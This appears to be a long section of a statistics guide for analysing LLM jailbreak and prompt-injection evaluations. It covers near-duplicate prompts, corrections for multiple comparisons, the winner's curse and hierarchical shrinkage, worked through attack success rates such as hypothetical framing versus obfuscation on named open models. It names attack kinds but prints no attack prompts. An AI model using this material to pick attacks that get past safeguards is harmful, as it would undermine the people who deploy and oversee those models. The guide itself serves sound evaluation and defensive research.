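The effective sample size is the number of independent prompts that would give an equally precise estimate. With n prompts in groups of m, it is:

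effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here r is the correlation between results within a group. It is 0 if the versions' results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With a correlation of 0.5, the 100 prompts give about as much information as 33 independent ones. Running each prompt many times doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate for the same 20 requests more precise.

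Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, looked for groups of similar prompts in 15 widely used sets of test prompts, or parts of them, and found signs of clustering in all 15. They then ran four sets of attack prompts on two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, and used a statistical model to group prompts with similar meanings. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

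The correction considerably changed one comparison between the models. On a set of prompts about terminal control codes, the simple averages were 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. Giving each group of similar prompts equal weight changed the rates to 26% and 24%. With hand-labelled groups, they were 20% and 23%, so it was uncertain which model had the higher rate. Much of the original ten-point gap came from how many near-copies of each prompt the set contained.

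Some of the corrected confidence intervals were narrower than the simple ones, which is surprising if there is less independent information. They were narrower because they apply only to how the models perform on these particular groups of prompts. An interval for new kinds of attack would be wider, because it must also account for how much the results could change with a different set of groups.

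If near-duplicates made the 20 prompts worth fewer than about 13 independent ones, z for the paraphrase result would fall below 1.96, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. This may be too pessimistic, because comparing the models on the same prompts cancels some of what near-duplicates share, such as how hard a request is to refuse. But if paraphrasing defeats one wording of an attack on Llama and not on Mistral, it will probably do the same with a near-copy, and the comparison doesn't cancel that shared difference between the models.

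An evaluator can account for similar prompts by averaging the results within each group of them and treating each group as a single observation. If that leaves too few groups to detect an interaction, the evaluator needs prompts based on new ideas, because more versions of the old ones would add little.

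## Counting the comparisons

The interaction test assumes that the evaluator chose the comparison before seeing the results. More often, evaluators run every attack on every model, look through the table and test whatever stands out. The 2026 prompt-injection competition, which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes in full, covered 13 models and 41 scenarios, so a complete table of its results would have 533 cells. If no model had a special weakness and someone tested every cell at the 5% level, about 27 cells would still look significant. (The organisers left the first four scenarios out of their final results. The other 37 make 481 cells and about 24 false findings.)

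The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false finding in a set of tests. It is 64% for 20 independent tests at the 5% level and practically 100% for 533.

### Which comparisons belong to the family

The family of comparisons includes every test that could have produced a finding, whether or not the evaluator published the test. If an evaluator reports that model A is unusually vulnerable to role-play, but would have reported that model B is vulnerable to translation just as readily, both tests belong to the family.

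The number of comparisons in a family grows quickly. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives the example of a developer choosing among eight models and five prompts. Comparing every pair of the 40 combinations takes 780 tests. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) warns that a common error is to ignore comparisons that researchers ran but did not report.

Scoring the same responses in several ways adds more comparisons. The seven models and five kinds of attack in Niloy and Rahaman's study give 21 pairs of models and ten pairs of attacks, or 210 possible interactions. The study measured success in three ways, which raises the total to 630. These comparisons count even if most are never formally tested, because a reader who notices 82% in one row of the table and 18% in another, and tests only that pair, has already compared the rest by eye.

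The tests in a paper don't all belong to one family, though. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) groups tests "by their claims, not by convenience" and corrects the 16 behind its main claims together. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, declared two families before looking at any p values. For a ranking of ten models, one family had the nine comparisons between neighbours and the other had all 45 pairs. An evaluator can also test a single main hypothesis without correction and treat everything else as exploratory, but only if they write that hypothesis down before seeing the data.

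### Three corrections on one list

Suppose an evaluator tests eight possible weaknesses and sorts the p values from smallest to largest. Six are below 0.05. Each correction uses a different set of cut-offs for the sorted p values.

| Rank | p value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini–Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
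| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.026 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Findings kept | | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With eight tests, each has a 0.625% chance of a false finding, so the chance of at least one false finding is no more than 5%, even if the tests overlap. Multiplying each p value by eight and comparing it with 0.05 gives the same answer.

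Holm's method starts with the same cut-off for the smallest p value, then divides 0.05 by seven for the next, by six for the one after, and so on. It stops at the first p value that is above its cut-off, here 0.026. The later cut-offs can be higher because, if the first finding is real, only seven tests remain that could produce a false one. If it is false, the error has already happened, and the first cut-off limited the chance of that. Holm's method controls the family-wise error rate as strictly as Bonferroni's and never keeps fewer findings.

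The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. Its cut-off for the kth smallest of the eight p values is k × 0.05 ÷ 8. The evaluator finds the largest p value that meets its cut-off and keeps it and all smaller ones. In the table, 0.026 misses its cut-off but stays because 0.030 passes. If none of the eight weaknesses existed, an average of about 8 × 0.030 = 0.24 p values would be 0.030 or lower. Five are, so no more than about 5% of those five should be false. Including 0.045 would raise that limit to 6%.

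The 5% applies to the list as a whole, so an evaluator who picks one entry to publish alone loses the guarantee. The weakest finding on the list is also more doubtful than the strongest. The method can fail when tests depend on one another in certain ways. A variant called e-BH, which replaces p values with another measure of evidence, avoids this problem.

Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to 60 tests of how changes to a prompt affect different tasks. Chance alone would give about three p values below 0.05. They found 11, two of which remained significant after the correction. The other nine are probably not all false positives, since 11 is well above three, but there is no way to tell from the data which are real. Gong and Wen therefore reported the two as confirmed and the rest as exploratory.

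The right method for a safety evaluator depends on how the result will be used. Holm's method suits a published claim that one named model has a special weakness, especially if a developer may build a fix because of it. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, where checking a false lead takes only a few more runs and missing a weakness could do much more harm. Bonferroni's method is handy for judging someone else's claim, because it needs only one p value and the number of comparisons.

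The choice between similar correction methods matters less than the choice of family. In Arawjo's simulations with pass/fail results, the chance of correctly separating the best option from all the others averaged 21.0% with Bonferroni's method and 21.9% with Holm's.

### A permutation test on the largest gap

Bonferroni's and Holm's methods can be too strict when tests overlap, as they do when several comparisons share a model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Six uncorrected tests, one for each pair, produced at least one false finding 19% of the time, compared with 26% for six independent tests. Bonferroni's correction lowered the rate to 4.2%, so here it was only slightly too strict.

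A permutation test uses the data to account for the overlap between comparisons. Suppose seven models answer the same 50 prompts, and the largest gap between any two failure rates is 30 percentage points. If the models were equally vulnerable to each prompt, it wouldn't matter which model gave which response. A program therefore shuffles the seven results for each prompt among the models at random, then recalculates all 21 gaps and records the largest. It repeats this 10,000 times. The p value is the share of rounds in which the largest gap was at least 30 points. Because each round compares the observed gap with the largest of 21, the p value needs no further correction for the number of comparisons.

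However, like Rahul and colleagues' shuffling test, this one removes differences in overall vulnerability, so a small p value may only mean that one model is worse at everything. To look for a special weakness, the program should instead generate random tables from the additive baseline and record each table's largest departure from that baseline.

Tests that resample the data in this way need the individual results, which many papers don't publish. They can also be unreliable when failures are rare. Arawjo recommends one of them, the Romano–Wolf method, for 30 or more prompts, but prefers a refinement of Holm's method if any group has fewer than five cases of the rarer outcome. The safest models in an evaluation will often have fewer than five failures.

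### Two findings from the seven-model study

The paraphrase defence seemed to work on Llama-3.1-8B but not on Mistral-7B, with a p value of about 0.015. Niloy and Rahaman tested four defences, and a similar difference between the models on any of them would have supported their conclusion that a defence's effectiveness depends on the model. Bonferroni's method multiplies the p value by four, which gives about 0.06. Holm's method gives the same figure because it also multiplies the smallest p value by the number of tests.

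The perplexity filter, which tries to block unusual-looking text, belongs in the family even though it changed neither model's success rate. An evaluator who drops a test because of its result is selecting again, and the correction no longer covers everything they looked at. Here, dropping the filter would leave three defences and a corrected p value of about 0.045, just below the usual threshold. If Niloy and Rahaman had tried the four defences on all seven models, there would have been 84 comparisons, and a finding would have needed a p value below 0.0006.

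A corrected p value of 0.06 doesn't show that paraphrasing works equally well on both models either.

The study's most extreme interaction holds up much better. It compares two Llama models on hypothetical framing and obfuscation, with 50 prompts for each rate:

| | Hypothetical framing | Obfuscation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82% | 60% |
| Llama-3-8B | 18% | 64% |

In log-odds, the gap between the models is 3.03 for hypothetical framing and −0.17 for obfuscation. These gaps differ by 3.20, with a standard error of 0.66, so z is about 4.8 and the p value is about 0.0000014. Multiplying the p value by 210 gives 0.0003, and multiplying it by 630, to allow for the three measures of success, gives 0.0009. The finding would remain significant after correction for about 35,000 comparisons.

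Chance is therefore a poor explanation for this contrast, but that doesn't make it a model-specific vulnerability. By the same formula, which can't handle counts of zero, five other contrasts also remain significant after correction for 210 comparisons. All six compare hypothetical framing with obfuscation, and each pairs Llama-3.2-3B or Mistral-7B with one of Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. Success rates on hypothetical framing range from 18% to 94%, with Qwen2.5-7B at 66% and Gemma2-9B at 56%. Models clearly differ in how much this framing affects them, but Llama-3.2-3B is not a lone exception.

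The judge is a bigger problem. It rated only three of Llama-3.2-3B's 250 responses across all attacks as fully harmful, and only four of Llama-3-8B's. So at least 38 of the 41 successes behind the 82% were responses it rated as partly harmful, and nobody had validated its ratings. Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't remove a judge's bias. Arawjo describes a case in which a panel of six AI judges scored student writing on four topics. After Holm's correction, three of the six differences between topics were significant, one with p = 0.0003, but trained human raters' scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

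Near-duplicate prompts could also leave the contrast no longer statistically significant after correction for 210 comparisons. This would happen if the 50 prompts of each kind were equivalent to fewer than about 29 independent ones.

### Why the largest estimate is usually too large

Correcting the p value does not change the estimate itself, which is usually exaggerated if the evaluator picked it because it was the largest. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines one version of it as the difference between the simple estimate for the selected option and that option's true average.

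Suppose 20 models each fail 20% of the time, and an evaluator runs each one 50 times. The standard error of each measured rate is 5.7 percentage points. The highest of the 20 rates will be about 31% on average, although the model that produced it is no weaker than the rest.

Real models do differ, so part of the top result's lead is usually real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for choosing the best-measured of several changes to an AI system. The same formula applies to the worst-measured of several models:

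expected exaggeration = (1 − r) × s × k

Here s is the standard deviation of the measured rates, and r is the share of their variance that reflects real differences. For K models, the factor k is the average value of the largest of K random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 models, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

If half the variance in the example were real, s would be 8.0 points. The highest measured rate would average about 35%, which is 15 points above the mean, and the formula gives an exaggeration of 7.5 points. That model's true rate would therefore be about 27.5%, so half of its apparent excess would be due to chance.

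Reporting only favourable results makes the bias worse. Suppose a fix makes a model worse by one standard error, and an evaluator reports it only if it seems to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* calculates that the reported results will be too favourable by an average of 1.53 standard errors, so the harmful fix will seem to help by about half a standard error on average.

A strict correction has a similar effect, because only very large estimates pass it. In the Llama contrast, the estimate of 3.20 means the odds ratio between the two models was 25 times as large for hypothetical framing as for obfuscation. The ordinary 95% confidence interval for this figure runs from about 7 to 90. Widening it to allow for 210 contrasts gives about 2 to 280, so the true interaction could be far smaller than the estimate.

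*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that the bias arises because researchers use the same data to select a model and to evaluate it. Evaluating the selected model on new runs removes the bias. Shrinkage, which moves each model's estimate towards the other models' results, reduces it without new data.

### Which gaps between models survive

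Several 2026 papers checked how many published differences between models remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The papers mostly cover accuracy on exam questions, not safety, and the differences they check are level differences, which are easier to detect than interactions.

Chandrahas examined nine models' published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models requires 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 percentage points over GPT-4o. Before correction, each of these three gaps had a p value of only about 0.02 or 0.03.

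The correction was mild despite the 36 comparisons. The other 33 gaps passed first, so Holm's method divided the significance threshold by only three when it reached these. Bonferroni's method would have divided it by 36, and all three would have missed by a wide margin. Chandrahas didn't have the models' answers to individual questions, which would have allowed a more sensitive paired test, so three is probably an upper bound on the number of gaps that fail.

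Mandujano Reyes did have the answers that six small models gave to 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models' accuracy ranged from 24% to 29%. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three still did after either a Bonferroni or a Holm correction. One of those three was borderline, because a second reasonable analysis gave it a p value of 0.0034, just above the cut-off of 0.0033.

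Kotawala used a stricter standard than statistical significance, counting a gap as resolved only if the benchmark is large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size, which means z must be at least 2.8. On a public leaderboard, 11 of 40 comparisons were unresolved before correction, and 14 were unresolved after Bonferroni or Holm correction. Before correction, every gap of up to two percentage points was unresolved and every gap above five was resolved. No gap above five points lost significance under the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

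Among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were statistically unresolved. That number stayed the same after correcting for nine comparisons, or even for all 45 possible pairs. It rose to six after allowing for similar questions within each subject, so treating related questions as independent distorted this ranking more than ignoring the number of comparisons did.

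Safety evaluators can apply the same corrections. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten models on 1,445 prompts and divided the significance cut-off of 0.05 by 45, the number of model pairs. The differences it reports as significant meet the resulting cut-off of 0.0011.

With few test items, correcting for multiple comparisons can leave almost no detectable differences. In one of Arawjo's examples, a student compares eight prompts for one model, which makes 28 pairs. The corrected analysis ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of repeated samples with 20 test items, but in 97% with 80. An evaluator with too many comparisons can therefore collect more data instead of testing fewer of them.

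### Failures found after thousands of tries

A tester who breaks a model on the ten-thousandth attempt, and can then break it again whenever they like, has found a real failure. The 9,999 unsuccessful attempts don't make the attack less dangerous, and correcting for them would be a mistake.

The tester still has to rule out a mistake by the judge, which becomes more likely as the number of tries grows. The tester can do this by reading the response and running the attack again, and neither step depends on how many attacks came before. Only the new runs can also give an unbiased estimate of how often the attack works.

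The number of attempts does matter if an evaluator claims that a failure is specific to one model. Suppose the evaluator runs 1,000 attacks once on each of 13 models, and every attack has a 10% chance of working on each model. About 370 of the attacks will work on exactly one model. Each of these is a real failure that seems specific to that model, although all 13 models are equally vulnerable to every attack.

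A similar problem arises when someone infers a pattern from a few failures. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish failure cases, which are individual examples, from failure modes, which predict the kinds of input on which a model will fail. They had AI agents look for patterns in other models' behaviour, such as dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They then tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries. When the agents relied on their own judgement instead of statistical tests, the false discovery rate was between about 40% and 95%, depending on the search method.

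Madras and colleagues then gave the agents half of the queries for searching and kept the other half for testing what they found, using e-BH with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate. This brought the rate down to around the limit, but the agents also found 36% fewer true patterns on average. Some of the missed patterns could be dangerous weaknesses, so candidates that miss the cut-off may be worth testing again. A safety team also needs to look into any harmful response it can reproduce, whether or not the response fits a pattern.

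## Estimating all models together

Shrinkage moves every model's measured rate towards the average of all the models, and moves noisy measurements further than precise ones. Unlike a correction for multiple comparisons, this reduces the winner's curse.

### How far to move each estimate

The simplest version is a weighted average:

estimate = w × the model's own rate + (1 − w) × the average rate of all the models

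The weight w depends on two variances. The between-model variance describes how much the models' true failure rates differ. The sampling variance is the square of the standard error of one model's measured rate.

w = between-model variance ÷ (between-model variance + sampling variance)

If the models hardly differ, w is close to 0 and every estimate moves almost all the way to the average. If they differ a lot, or if the evaluator has run each model thousands of times, w is close to 1 and the estimates barely move.

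This weight minimises the expected squared error of the weighted average. The weighted average keeps a share w of the chance error in a model's measured rate and loses a share 1 − w of the model's real distance from the average across models. Its expected squared error is therefore w² × sampling variance + (1 − w)² × between-model variance. When the two variances are equal, w is 0.5 and the expected squared error is half that of the measured rate.

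An evaluator can estimate the between-model variance from the measured rates. These rates vary both because the models differ and because of chance, so the evaluator subtracts the sampling variance from the variance of the measured rates, using zero if the result is negative. This makes w the same quantity as r in the winner's curse formula, the share of the variance that reflects real differences.

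The idea goes back to the statistician Charles Stein. In 1956 he proved that, for three or more averages estimated together, some method always has a smaller expected total squared error than using each measured average as it stands. In the 1970s Bradley Efron and Carl Morris explained Stein's result as a way of learning w from the data. They tried it on 18 baseball players, using their batting averages after 45 turns at bat to predict the rest of the season. The shrunken averages had less than a third of the total squared error of the raw ones.

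### Two kinds of attack on seven models

Niloy and Rahaman ran 50 prompts of each kind on each model, so shrinkage estimates are easy to calculate by hand. The table uses the content judge's rates for two kinds of attack.

| Model | Obfuscation, measured | Obfuscation, after shrinkage | Hypothetical framing, measured | Hypothetical framing, after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 62% | 94% | 92% |
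| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 62% | 82% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 62% | 66% | 65% |
| Gemma2-9B | 56% | 62% | 56% | 56% |
| Phi-4-14B | 62% | 62% | 32% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 62% | 26% | 27% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64% | 62% | 18% | 19% |

For obfuscation, the measured rates have a variance of about 25 (in squared percentage points), while the sampling variance alone is about 47. The rates therefore differ less than those of seven equally vulnerable models usually would. A chi-squared test, which compares the spread of the rates with the spread expected from chance, gives 3.1, compared with an average of 6 for seven equally vulnerable models. The estimated between-model variance is zero, so w is zero and all seven estimates move to the average of 62%, which removes Mistral's ten-point lead.

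For hypothetical framing, the variance of the measured rates is about 849 and the average sampling variance is about 35. That leaves 814 for real differences, so w is 0.96 and no estimate moves by more than two points. The chi-squared value is 102.

Neither column separates a model's weakness to a particular attack from its general weakness, though. Mistral's 92% on hypothetical framing partly reflects its weakness to almost every attack. Shrinking the obfuscation column by itself also hides how unusual it is for Mistral to have an ordinary rate.

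### A model with a term for the special weakness

To separate a model's general level from its special weaknesses, an evaluator can analyse the whole table at once with a hierarchical model, which estimates many related quantities together and learns from the data how much they vary. A suitable one for failures is:

log-odds of failure = overall level + AI model + kind of attack + prompt + AI model by kind of attack

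| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| AI model | How much more often this model fails than the average model, across all attacks |
| Kind of attack | How well this kind of attack works, across all models |
| Prompt | How well one prompt works compared with others of its kind |
| AI model by kind of attack | What remains for this model and this kind of attack after the other terms |

The first four terms of the sum make up the additive baseline, and the last term is the departure from it. A model-specific claim concerns only this last term. The analysis estimates a separate variance for each kind of term. If the variance of the last term is close to zero, the models differ only in their overall level of vulnerability, and the analysis shrinks all the apparent model-specific weaknesses to almost nothing.

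The separate terms matter because shrinkage assumes the quantities are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data nobody had a reason to expect one to be higher than another. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don’t Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, warn against treating a structured table as one long list of exchangeable groups. Shrinking all 35 rates in the seven-model table towards a single average makes no sense, because anyone would expect direct requests to work less often than obfuscation.

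Fitting the full statistical model normally requires software, but a rough version for two kinds of attack can be done by hand. Subtracting an AI model's log-odds on obfuscation from its log-odds on hypothetical framing cancels its general level of vulnerability. The result is the difference between the two attacks that all models share, plus this model's own departure from that difference.

| Model | Framing minus obfuscation, in log-odds | Distance from the average (standard error) | w | Distance after shrinkage |
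|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.81 | 2.05 (0.67) | 0.80 | 1.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.11 | 1.35 (0.47) | 0.89 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.17 | 0.42 (0.42) | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.00 | 0.24 (0.40) | 0.92 | 0.22 |
| Phi-4-14B | −1.24 | −1.00 (0.42) | 0.91 | −0.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −1.21 (0.43) | 0.91 | −1.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.09 | −1.85 (0.47) | 0.89 | −1.65 |

The seven differences have a variance of 2.02, and the average sampling variance is 0.23, which leaves a between-model variance of about 1.80, or a standard deviation of 1.34. So the models do differ in how they respond to these two attacks, even after their general levels cancel out. Mistral starts furthest from the average, but its estimate is also the noisiest, because only three of its 50 responses to hypothetical framing were not failures. Its estimate therefore moves the most toward the average and ends up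 about as far from it as Llama-3-8B is on the other side. The models are spread along a range, with no outlier.

With this shortcut, we can't tell whether Mistral is unusually weak to framing or unusually resistant to obfuscation. The full model would also use the results from the other three kinds of attack, which suggest that Mistral is unusually resistant to obfuscation. Four models in the table complied with none of the 50 direct requests, which makes their measured log-odds infinite. The full model would draw on the other results to give finite estimates for them.

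Estimating the prompt term requires the individual responses, which Niloy and Rahaman offer on request. Because every model answered the same prompts, this term can keep a strong prompt from counting as a weakness of any one model. If a set contains clusters of similar prompts, the analysis also needs terms for each cluster and for each model's reaction to it. Otherwise, a model that is vulnerable to one often-repeated idea would appear vulnerable to that whole kind of attack.

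### Does shrinkage replace a correction?

Gelman and colleagues argue that a hierarchical model often makes a separate correction for multiple comparisons unnecessary. Bonferroni's method widens the intervals around the estimates without moving them. A hierarchical model shrinks the estimates toward each other, which reduces the differences between them proportionally more than it reduces their uncertainty. When all the estimates are equally precise, shrinkage multiplies the difference between two of them by a factor w between 0 and 1, and the standard error of that difference by √w, so the z-score is also multiplied by √w.

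How strict the hierarchical model is depends on the data. A z of 2.5 becomes 2.45 when w is 0.96, but 1.1 when w is 0.2. For the 21 pairs among seven models, Bonferroni's method requires a z of at least 3.04 however much the models differ. The hierarchical model is stricter than Bonferroni's method when w is below about 0.42 and more lenient when w is above that.

The best-known example is a study of coaching for the SAT, a university entrance exam, at eight American high schools. The measured benefits ranged from −3 to 28 points, with standard errors between 9 and 18. Gelman and colleagues simulated 1,000 repetitions of such a study, in which the true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points between schools. Ordinary tests on the 28 pairs of schools produced at least one significant difference in 47% of the repetitions, and only 63% of all the significant differences were in the right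 direction. The hierarchical model produced at least one in 5% of the repetitions, and 89% of its significant differences were in the right direction.

When groups really differ, a hierarchical model can find more differences than a classical correction does. Gelman and colleagues compared US states' average mathematics scores, which differ widely. With a hierarchical model, they could make more comparisons with confidence than with the false discovery rate correction in official use.

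Their argument also depends on which errors matter. They think two groups are rarely exactly equal, so they worry less about finding a difference where none exists than about getting its direction or size badly wrong. Critics who do care about false differences find the argument less satisfying.

In *Should we be concerned about multiple comparisons in hierarchical Bayesian models?*, Ogle, Peltier and colleagues (2019) tested the argument for ecologists. They simulated 2,016 situations, 100 times each. Each situation had 5, 10 or 20 groups, with some pairs of groups exactly equal and the others different. The hierarchical model's family-wise error rate was never higher than that of separate estimates, but it still exceeded 5% in about 73% of the situations. Unequal sample sizes made the error rate worse.

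This happens because w depends on all the groups together. If most of them differ widely, w is close to 1, and the few equal pairs get almost no protection. Ogle and colleagues measured the strength of shrinkage with an index that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete) and is about 1 − w in simple balanced cases. The error rate fell to 5% only when the index was above about 0.5 to 0.65, depending on the number of groups and the balance of the data. That corresponds to a w below about 0.35 to 0.5, in line with the 0.42 calculated above.

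For hypothetical framing, w is 0.96, so testing all 21 pairs of models after shrinkage would be practically the same as testing them without correction. An evaluator who wants to publish a claim about one of those pairs should still use Holm's method. For attacks on which the models hardly differ, such as obfuscation here, shrinkage is already stricter than the correction.

The argument also assumes that the statistical model and its prior are correct, as *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) states. A prior describes which values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data, and Bayesian methods combine it with the data. A hierarchical model also accounts only for the comparisons included in it. After seeing the results, Niloy and Rahaman decided to count partly harmful responses as successes, and no term in the model represents that decision.

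Gelman (2014, *In one of life's horrible ironies, I wrote a paper*) remarked that he now spent lots of time worrying about multiple comparisons. He pointed to his newer paper with Eric Loken on why such comparisons can be a problem even for researchers who chose their hypothesis in advance and never went looking for a significant result.

### Few models, and related ones

An evaluator has only one data point per model for estimating the between-model variance, and usually has few models. With 20 models, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the variance of the measured rates is about twice the estimate. With seven models it is about five times the estimate, and with three models about 40 times.

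For obfuscation, the estimated between-model variance was zero, but the data are also compatible with true rates that vary by a standard deviation of 8.5 points. In that case w would be 0.6, and Mistral's 72% would move to 68% instead of 62%. The seven identical estimates in the first table therefore suggest more uniformity than the data can establish. The data contain no evidence of a difference, but more prompts might well reveal one.

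A full Bayesian analysis handles this better because it averages over all plausible values of the between-model variance. In the coaching study, the single best estimate of the variance between schools was also zero, which would have given every school the same estimated effect. Averaging over the plausible values instead gave estimates ranging from 5 to 11 points.

But averaging makes the result depend on the prior, and this dependence is stronger when there are fewer models. With three or four models, the evaluator's opinion about how much models differ may largely determine the estimate of how much they differ. In that case, the evaluator should repeat the analysis with a much wider and a much narrower prior and report both results.

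The shortage of data is worse when models come from the same developer, because their results tend to be correlated. Suppose an evaluator tests four models from each of five developers, and the correlation within a developer is 0.5. By the formula for near-duplicate prompts, those 20 models provide roughly as much information about the average as eight unrelated ones. If one developer supplies most of the models, the average mostly describes that developer's models, and an ordinary model from elsewhere can look like an outlier.

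The usual solution is to add a level to the hierarchy for developers. Each developer gets a term, and its models vary around it. The analysis shrinks each model's estimate towards its developer's average, and each developer's average towards the average of all developers. This also helps separate model-specific weaknesses from shared ones. If the developer's other models have the same weakness, the developer term accounts for most of it, and the evaluator has found a weakness of the developer's models rather than of one model.

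Estimating the extra level requires several developers with several models each. Three of the seven models in Niloy and Rahaman's study come from Meta and the other four from four different developers, so only Meta's models show how much models from the same developer vary. They vary a lot on the contrast between framing and obfuscation, where Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B lie well below the average and Llama-3.2-3B lies well above it. Nothing in these results suggests that Meta's models react similarly to hypothetical framing, but three models are too few to settle the question.

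### When one model really is different

Shrinkage reduces the total error over all models, but it can make the estimate for an individual model worse. In Efron and Morris's baseball data, Roberto Clemente had the highest early batting average, 40.0%. Shrinkage lowered his estimate to about 29%, but he was an unusually good hitter and hit 34.6% for the rest of the season, so the shrunken estimate was about as wrong as the raw one.

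An evaluator looking for model-specific vulnerabilities cares most about the exceptional model. Suppose nine models fail 10% of the time and a tenth fails 40% of the time, and the evaluator runs each model 20 times. The between-model variance is 90 and the average sampling variance is about 53, so w is about 0.63. Even if the tenth model's measured rate is exactly right, shrinkage will move it from 40% to about 30%. With 200 runs of each model, w would be about 0.94 and the estimate would stay above 38%.

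Cancer researchers face this problem in basket trials, which test one drug on several kinds of cancer that share a genetic change. Each kind of cancer is a "basket" and often has only a few patients. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* explains that the shared change makes it reasonable to assume that the drug will have similar effects across baskets, so trialists use data from the other baskets when estimating its effect in each one. They call this "borrowing information", and it is a form of shrinkage. The assumption can fail, as it did with vemurafenib, a drug for cancers with a mutated BRAF gene, which works against melanoma and lung cancer but not against bowel cancer.

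In *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials* (2013), Freidlin and Korn questioned whether borrowing is useful at all in such trials. They argued that with ten baskets or fewer, the results contain too little information to show whether the baskets are alike. The analysis then borrows when it shouldn't, and a drug that works in most cancers appears to work in the others too.

*IBIS*, a paper on a newer trial design, shows in simulations how large this error can be. When the drug worked in none of the subgroups, the plain hierarchical model and separate analyses had the same family-wise error rate, about 10%. In one simulated situation where the drug worked in only some subgroups, the hierarchical model gave a false positive in at least one of the others 77% of the time, compared with less than 1% for separate analyses. But it also detected every subgroup that benefited in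 almost all the simulated trials, while separate analyses did so in only 37%. In another situation, the hierarchical model made more than three times as many errors as separate analyses and was slightly less likely to detect every subgroup that benefited.

The same mistake can occur in an AI evaluation. If most models resist an attack, the analysis pulls the estimate for the one vulnerable model towards the others and understates its weakness. It also makes a resistant model look worse than it is when most others are vulnerable, so the developer may add an unnecessary fix.

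Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, proposed a remedy that lets the analysis treat a basket as separate from the group. *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* explains that each basket has some prior probability of being exchangeable with the others. If it is, its log-odds come from the common distribution, and the analysis shrinks them as usual. If it isn't, they come from a wide distribution of their own, and the analysis estimates them almost separately. The data update each basket's probability, and the final estimate averages the two versions, weighted by the updated probability.

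Suppose that the tenth model, which failed in eight of 20 runs, starts with a 50% chance of belonging with the other nine. Suppose also that the nine vary around 10% with a standard deviation of 0.3 in log-odds, and that the separate distribution has the same centre and a standard deviation of 1.5. Eight failures are about 22 times as likely under the separate distribution, so the probability that the model belongs to it rises to about 96%, and the model's estimated failure rate falls from 40% to about 35.5%. A model with four failures in 20 runs would have a 42% chance of belonging to the separate distribution, and its estimate would fall from 20% to about 15%. The method therefore leaves an extreme result mostly intact while still shrinking a mild excess that could easily be luck.

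Neuenschwander and colleagues' method doesn't fully answer Freidlin and Korn's objection, because the analyst has to choose the starting probability and the width of the separate distribution, and a handful of baskets provides little information about either. But the method suits the question here, because an evaluator who suspects a model-specific vulnerability can report the probability that the model stands apart from the others, together with the assumptions behind it.

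Drug regulators have accepted borrowing in some cases. *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* quotes an earlier draft guidance in which the FDA conceded that strict control of false positives generally limits or removes the benefits of borrowing. The agency did not prohibit borrowing, but asked companies to discuss such designs early. *Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* describes the approval of belimumab for children with lupus. The trial had 93 children, and the analysis borrowed from two large trials in adults. According to that paper, such an analysis is more credible if the investigators fix the weight of the borrowed data in advance. The paper also mentions tipping-point analysis, which finds the weight at which the conclusion would change.

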